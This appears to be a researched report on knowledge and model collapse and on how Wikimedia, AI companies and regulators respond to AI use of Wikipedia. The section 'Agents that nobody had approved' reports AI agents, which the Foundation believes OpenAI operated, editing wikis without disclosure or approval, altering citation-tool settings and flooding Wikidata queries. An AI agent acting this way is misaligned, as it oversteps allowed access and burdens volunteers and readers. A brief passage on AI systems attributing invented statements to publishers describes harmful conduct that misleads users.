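*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in another extension of their model. If AI adds any general knowledge, the stock can no longer fall to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. They name formal proof checking as a field where AI can add such knowledge, and after the proofs of 2026, this extension is the right version of the model for mathematics.

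Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next one arrives. On Wikipedia, a small group of committed editors does much of the work and can teach newcomers. If some people contribute regardless of private reward, their work has the same effect in the equation as knowledge from AI, and prevents a complete collapse but not a long decline.

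### Cheap answers that leave out the unusual

An earlier model, from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), reaches a similar outcome through a different mechanism. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample that leaves out the tails, or buy neither. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge.

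Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.09 without a discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount.

People in the model earn more when a sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable and people have a reason to seek them out. The faster they notice this, the less knowledge narrows. Without generations, knowledge narrows once and then stops. It keeps narrowing only when new generations take what the previous one knew as the full range of what there is to know.

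The default AI in Peterson's model is also very narrow. It leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which would be about 45 percent of a normal distribution. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Better AI therefore solves the problem in Peterson's model, but it can make matters worse in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Wright and colleagues measured a rise in variety up to GPT-5, which is reassuring about Peterson's problem but doesn't address the one Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

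### Language models trained on their own output

Peterson's term resembles "model collapse", a separate problem concerning what LLMs learn from text that other LLMs wrote. Model collapse could happen even if people's habits never changed.

Sampling is the basic mechanism by which rare facts are lost. In the earlier Everest example, one training sentence in ten gave the height as 8,850 metres. Suppose an LLM that reproduces that distribution perfectly generates ten sentences, and the next LLM learns only from those. There is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them mentions 8,850, in which case no later generation can recover it. Common facts survive this process much longer than rare ones.

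Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the problem using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on text from Wikipedia, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later versions were worse at predicting the original text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth version listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round's training data, performance fell only slightly.

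A preprint of this research had circulated since 2023, and a reply appeared in April 2024, before the journal version. The reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), argued that new text on the web joins the old text instead of replacing it. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories and found that errors rose with each generation of models when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the earlier ones. The larger dataset alone did not explain this, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they used an equally large set of purely generated stories.

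They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the total is n times that amount. With accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, because its output is a shrinking part of the data. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that amount, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

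A model can lose details even when its error is limited. In the same paper, an image model trained on accumulated pictures of faces seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with a limit on error, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because developers don't throw away all their human data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

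Keeping old text also doesn't help an LLM learn what has changed since people wrote it. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained successive versions of OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. For each version, 30 percent of the training text was fresh and the previous version wrote the rest. When each person had a 40 percent chance of moving between versions, models that started from the previous version's parameters gave an outdated city for 21 percent of people. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3 percent.

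Fresh text may also be hard to recognise. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person can write an article based on a chatbot's answer. An AI detector would classify the article as human-written, although its substance came from the chatbot.

### Who keeps finding things out

Le connects the training problem with the choices people make. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out for yourself costs c. People who find out are always right, so they gain 1 − c. People who ask an LLM pay nothing and gain a on average, where a is its accuracy. If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask, less fresh knowledge reaches the next LLM, and its accuracy falls. If a is lower, people go back to finding out. The process settles at

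a = 1 − c

When c is 0.3, the LLM ends up 70 percent accurate, and people are no better off than before it existed. Some people must still find things out for themselves to keep it that accurate. If 5 percent of facts change per generation and the LLM copies everything else perfectly, new human findings must make up about 12 percent of its training text.

The pessimistic welfare result depends on everyone having the same learning costs. When Le spread these costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 and assumed that LLMs wrote 30 percent of the training text directly, the average gain was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without an LLM. People who found learning hardest benefited most.

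Checking helps even more. If checking an answer subtracts 0.05 from people's gain, and they research the question themselves only when the answer is wrong, the average gain rises to 0.93 and what they write is correct. This strongly supports making sources easy to open and compare with the answer. But the model assumes that people who can check will share what they find, and Le has not tested it with real users, many of whom never open the links they already have.

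## How Wikimedia, AI companies and regulators have responded

In several of these models, a shared archive declines even though everyone who uses AI acts sensibly, so its future may depend on what organisations do. AI use can cause a site such as Wikipedia to lose readers, future contributors and credit for its work, and to spend more money serving automated traffic. Most responses so far deal with credit or money.

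### What bots cost Wikimedia

Serving a Wikipedia page costs least when many people want the same one. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the Foundation runs two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of pages that people nearby have recently opened. When a famous person dies and a million readers open the same article, nearly all of them get a stored copy. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests usually go to a main data centre, which costs more.

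Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work for the Foundation, report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots account for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic. An average bot view therefore causes about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a human one, since (65/35) ÷ (35/65) = 3.4. They noticed the problem when they saw that only a fraction of the resource-intensive requests ran a page's code as a browser would.

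When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article got 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Human viewers caused that surge, but the Wikimedia Foundation complains that crawlers now use so much capacity on ordinary days that less is left for such moments.

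It is hard to tell which companies are responsible for the load, so the load figures can't be used to work out how much any particular AI company owes. In a talk quoted by The Signpost, Lavagetto said that most of the traffic labelled as coming from OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's crawlers really comes from many cloud providers. Other operators are apparently using those companies' names.

Some volunteers think the Foundation is partly to blame. The editor HaeB pointed out in a comment under the republished article that responsible users are supposed to download dumps, but that the Foundation had published no dump of Wikimedia Commons, its library of images and video, for over a decade. Mueller replied that scrapers also collect text that is available in dumps, because companies prefer one tool that works on every website, but agreed that dumps might help researchers and independent developers.

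HaeB also worried about the right to fork, the freedom to copy a whole project and run it elsewhere if the Foundation ever goes wrong. In its rules at the time, the Foundation asked crawlers to download media at no more than 25 megabits (3.125 megabytes) per second. Commons held 144 million files. If the average file were 3 megabytes (an illustrative figure), the collection would total 432 million megabytes, and copying it at that speed would take more than four years.

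### Limits on automated access

In March 2026 the Foundation announced limits on software that uses its APIs to read or edit its sites. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces the announcement. About a third of API requests came from software that did not identify itself, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share to prioritize human readers and volunteers' tools.

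MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* gives the early figures, which the Foundation said might change. A program identifiable only by its internet address can make 500 requests an hour, and one that logs in can make 10,000. Bots that a wiki community has approved get much higher limits. If each request returned one article, a logged-in program could copy all 7 million English articles in about a month, while an anonymous one would need about 19 months. Downloading a dump is far quicker than either, so the limits don't block access to the text. They mainly affect companies that want constantly updated copies, which the Foundation directs to its paid service in the announcement.

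Volunteer programmers objected to doing extra work because of other people's scraping. One argued on Wikitech-l (2026), the mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, that the new login method was difficult to add to a home-made bot and that nobody had shown that such bots were the problem. The Foundation answered that tools running on its cloud service would be exempt.

The Wikimedia Foundation also says it now detects and blocks billions of bot requests that break its rules. These measures reduce costs and protect readers from slow pages. However, an operator can stay below the limit for each address by spreading requests over thousands of them, so the rules work best against companies willing to identify themselves.

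### Agents that nobody had approved

On 5 October 2026 Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote that an internal investigation had found activity by AI agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes her statement. The agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Commons and on Wikidata, a database of facts that software can read. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which "may have contributed to a partial outage" there in May.

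The agents also edited Wikimedia's wikis. Almost all of these edits were tests in practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considers those potentially malicious. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that nobody followed those rules here. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

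OpenAI did not dispute that its agents had been active on Wikimedia's service. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and reports that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) reports that, two days after the statement, OpenAI said its own continuing investigation had so far not established that its agents affected the service in May.

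The two accounts are compatible, because the Foundation said only that the traffic may have contributed. A few million page requests would add little to the load on a group of sites that serve nearly 500 million human page views a day. The queries are a more likely cause, since the server has to compute an answer to each one, but confirming this would require data on how long each query took and how much computing it used.

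In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), Deckelmann's main complaint is that such traffic adds costs "for servers and humans". She also says it can shut out human visitors by overloading the system. She asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy to identify, so that website owners can decide how to treat them. That would make the March limits more effective and spare volunteers some of the work of identifying agents, which bandwidth figures don't measure.

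### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia Enterprise charges for speed and reliability rather than permission, because the licence already lets anyone copy the text. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, paid plans include daily snapshots, a continuous stream of changes and a request limit that depends on the price. They cover encyclopedia articles, Wikidata, the dictionary Wiktionary and images from Commons. Free plans offer less frequent updates.

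Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the customers the Foundation announced in January 2026. The prices are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company pays more than its traffic costs.

Enterprise earns little compared with the Foundation's budget. It brought in $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, according to the Foundation's accounts, less than 2 percent of total revenue of about $185 million. The next year it earned roughly $8 million, or about 4 percent. Its income has probably grown since the newer contracts began, but readers still donate many times as much. If donations fell by 8 percent, in line with the fall in page views that the Foundation reported in 2025, the loss would exceed Enterprise's income for that year. There is no sign of such a fall yet. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, describes the Foundation's finances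 for 2024–25 as "rosy".

Some volunteers object to Enterprise on principle. Quippd's *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers* (2026) calls it a betrayal of the people who write Wikipedia, because it gives large AI companies privileged access to their unpaid work. The essay also attacks the Foundation for dismissing union organisers, including some from a team that built tools for editors. According to Beutler Ink, more than 1,000 editors have signed a pledge of solidarity with the staff union. The pledge is a reminder that editors can stop working, but it is about the union and doesn't measure opposition to Enterprise.

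*Mining the commons*, a commentary in Internet Policy Review, accepts that the deals look like a sensible way to recover costs. But it finds them uncomfortably close to enclosure, the process by which landowners in early modern Europe fenced off land that villagers had shared. The comparison is only partly fair, because anyone can still read Wikipedia, download a dump and publish a copy. However, since March 2026 people who don't pay have had a slower connection than people who do, a difference that didn't exist in the same form before.

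If the Wikimedia Foundation doesn't charge some of the world's richest companies for the cost of serving them, its donors have to cover it. Charging seems the better choice, though it solves only the problem of cost.

### Credit, and what the licence requires

Wikimedia asks AI companies for more than the licence requires. According to Tech Digest's *Wikipedia slams AI firms for unauthorised scraping, demands fair use*, in November 2025 it urged them to credit the people whose work their systems use and to give users opportunities to visit Wikipedia. In an engineering presentation, the Wikimedia Foundation similarly expects heavy users to pay, to cite and link to what they use, and to help the community grow.

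The request also covers bare facts, which the licence does not cover. Anyone who republishes Wikipedia's text must give credit, link to the licence and say if they changed anything. Wikipedia accepts a link to the article as credit, since the article's history page names the contributors.

Lawyers disagree about how these terms apply to an LLM because the terms matter only where the law requires permission. If a court decides that training is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, a developer doesn't have to follow the licence's terms. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books for training, though both rulings depended on the facts of those cases.

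Another dispute is whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of some song lyrics, because a simple prompt could make them reproduce the lyrics. The same month the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Many websites repeat Wikipedia's text, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the Munich court's reasoning could apply to it.

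Even if a model did count as an adaptation of Wikipedia, its developer might not have to release it on the same terms. That duty applies when someone shares an adaptation with the public, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers shares only the model's answers. The licence is likely to cover only answers that stay close to an article's wording.

The Foundation would also find the licence hard to enforce, because volunteers keep the copyright in what they write. A lawsuit would normally need one or more of them as claimants, and each might own just a few sentences of an article. Appealing to AI companies is therefore more practical than it may seem.

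Better credit would repair only reputation unless it includes a link. A link could also help readership, but only if people follow it, and Agarwal and Sen found that few do so in AI Overviews.

### The strategy presented at Wikimania

The Wikimedia Foundation presented its AI strategy in July 2026 at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference. According to *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026), the strategy aims to stop the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. Claessens describes a lopsided exchange in which AI systems take a great deal from Wikipedia and don't always send back readers, contributors or revenue.

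The Foundation can do most about revenue, through Enterprise and the limits on bots, while its readership depends on how Google and the chatbot companies design their products. A white paper published the same month by Open Future and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss association, describes the early relationship with search engines as a symbiosis that later became unequal. Wikipedia had no contract that guaranteed visitors in return for its text, so it had no agreed terms to enforce when the exchange changed.

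Part of Wikimedia's response is therefore to focus on the readers who still visit. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), a volunteer's guide to the Foundation's technical work, includes a diagram of an "audience funnel". Marketers use such funnels to count how many people reach each stage and try to lose fewer before the next. In the invented example of the reader-contributor loop, an encyclopedia that loses 20 percent of its readers can keep growing if slightly more than one reader in 80,000 becomes an editor, instead of one in 100,000. The absolute change is small, but nobody has shown that a redesigned page can achieve it.

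Jimmy Wales has suggested that AI agents could also help editors by alerting them to obscure news they would otherwise miss, according to *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He would not let the agents edit articles directly, which is consistent with English Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text. Wales called the 8 percent fall in human traffic "meaningful" but "not a disaster". That is a reasonable description of the fall so far, but it may not apply to later years.

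### Opting out of Google's summaries

Unlike Wikipedia, most publishers need income from visits, and they would like to stop Google from summarising their pages. Until 2026, Google gave them no way to do this without damaging their place in ordinary search.

A website can block Google's crawler, but then its pages disappear from search results too. A separate setting, Google-Extended, keeps pages out of some training and answers for Google's Gemini models, but it doesn't affect AI Overviews. A tag that forbids Google to show any extract keeps a page's text out of Overviews, but it also removes the short description under the ordinary link, and people are less likely to click on a bare title.

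In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves. The finding covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026, the CMA proposed letting publishers stop Google from using their content in those features, or to train AI models outside search, while still appearing in ordinary results. It also proposed that Google take practical steps to credit publishers properly in AI answers. Google replied that it was exploring controls that would let websites opt out of its generative search features.

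Publishers' groups welcomed the principle but doubted that the choice would be much use. Google would still use the same crawler to collect pages for search and for AI, so publishers would have to trust the company to separate the two afterwards. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, argued that Google should be made to use separate crawlers. Publishers could then block one of them and check in their own records whether the block worked. Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but its point about verification is sound.

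A publisher that opts out alone may also gain nothing. If an Overview draws on five websites and one withdraws, Google can usually write much the same answer from the other four. The publisher then loses its link in the summary, while the summary still reduces clicks to the ordinary results below it. Opting out helps only if Google can't produce a good summary without that publisher, or if many publishers leave together. This puts an encyclopedia of widely known facts in a weaker position than a newspaper with exclusive reporting, though the newspaper loses that advantage once its rivals repeat the story.

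An opt-out could restore some readership and give publishers bargaining power. It is a poor fit for Wikipedia, because the Wikimedia Foundation exists to spread free knowledge and wants AI systems to use that knowledge, with credit.

### Complaints to the European Union

European publishers have asked competition authorities to go further. In the summer of 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that Google was misusing publishers' content in AI Overviews, and asked for temporary measures to prevent lasting harm. The European Publishers Council filed a separate complaint in February 2026.

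On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. Google says that its AI features lead people to ask more questions and give them new ways to discover websites. Agarwal and Sen found no clear evidence in their experiment that people search more.

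European competition investigations have no legal deadline and often last for years. If the Commission finds that Google broke the law, it can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct. An order could restore publishers' readership or lead to payments to them, but a fine would go to the EU's budget.

### Britannica's lawsuits

Encyclopaedia Britannica owns its articles, so it can go to court in a way that the Wikimedia Foundation can't. In September 2025, Britannica and its dictionary subsidiary, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in a federal court in New York. They objected to several kinds of copying, including when Perplexity's software collects their pages and when its answers repeat their text. One of their examples was Perplexity's definition of "plagiarize", which matched Merriam-Webster's.

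They sued OpenAI in the same court in March 2026. They allege that OpenAI used nearly 100,000 of their articles and entries to train its models, and that ChatGPT's answers take away readers who would otherwise have visited their sites. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available text is fair use.

In both lawsuits, Britannica and Merriam-Webster also make trademark claims, complaining that the systems sometimes make up statements and attribute them to the publishers. Gemini did something similar in the EBU audit, attributing claims to broadcasters that had never made them. False credit could harm a publisher known for accuracy more than missing credit would.

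A victory for Britannica could bring it damages, licence fees and more accurate credit. The effect on Wikipedia would be indirect. If courts decided that developers need permission to train on protected text, the conditions of Wikipedia's licence would begin to apply to training too. Such a ruling might also lead developers to rely more on Wikipedia, because its text would be among the best they could use without negotiating a price.

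### Recording what a system read

Credit depends on knowing which pages a system used, and currently only the company that runs it knows this. In their paper measuring the attribution gap, Strauss and colleagues recommended that companies disclose full records of searches and citations in a standard format.

For each answer, such a log would list the queries the system sent, the pages it got back, the passages it placed in the model's input and the pages it cited. Researchers could then separate pages the system only found from pages whose text was in the model's input. That would settle some open questions in existing audits, such as whether OpenAI's small gap is real.

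Searches can reveal illnesses and debts, so companies could not publish complete logs. They could show each publisher only the entries for its own pages, without the user's question, or let an independent auditor examine a sample. Publishers could compare the entries with their own server records, but this wouldn't catch every omission, because a system may read a stored copy of a page without visiting the site. Retrieval logs also don't cover pretraining, so if a model learned the height of Everest from Wikipedia that way and answered without searching, the log would be empty.

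### Sharing revenue between two sources

A log would show that a page was used. To share money, somebody also has to decide how much it contributed. Economists often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It imagines the sources arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each one its average contribution on arrival. For two sources, A and B, the formula is

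payment to A = ½ · [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the value of the answer that the system can write with the given sources.

The two pages about Everest, Alan Arnette's list of surveys (A) and EarthDate's account of Nepal's objections (B), can serve as an example, with invented values. An answer that uses both pages is worth 10 cents, one that uses only Arnette's is worth 6 cents, one that uses only EarthDate's is worth 4 cents, and one from pretraining alone is worth 2 cents.

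| Order of arrival | Arnette adds | EarthDate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Arnette, then EarthDate | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| EarthDate, then Arnette | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Arnette's site gets 5 cents and EarthDate gets 3. Their 8-cent total equals the amount the two pages added to the 2 cents the model could earn without them.

The method pays a source less when other sites copy it. Suppose Arnette's page alone were enough for a 10-cent answer. As the only source, it would earn 8 cents. If another website copied the page, either version would be enough, so each would earn 4 cents. With three copies, Arnette's page would earn 2 cents. Wikipedia would lose a great deal because so many sites repeat its text. A fair scheme would require finding out who published something first, which is often difficult.

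It also pays sites less as models learn more. If the next model learned both pages in pretraining and could write the 10-cent answer without retrieving anything, v(none) would be 10 and both sites would get nothing, even though the answer still relied on their work. Paying for pretraining would require estimating how much each training document mattered, perhaps with influence functions, and the companies would have to allow access to the model and its training text.

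Another obstacle is the amount of calculation. Two sources require four versions of the answer, and 10 require 1,024. In 2025 Zikun Ye and Hema Yoganarasimhan proposed grouping similar documents, calculating a value for each group and dividing it among the members, which greatly reduces the number of versions. Somebody still has to score each remaining version, and the audits of AI answers showed that an AI judge's scores can be far from people's.

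Commercial schemes use simpler rules or keep the details private. ProRata, a start-up and Wikimedia Enterprise customer, estimates how much each source contributes to its answers and shares half of the revenue accordingly. In August 2025 Perplexity announced a subscription that passes 80 percent of its revenue to participating publishers. Such schemes could pay a newspaper to keep reporting, but Wikipedia's share would go to the Foundation, which could spend it on servers and better editing tools.
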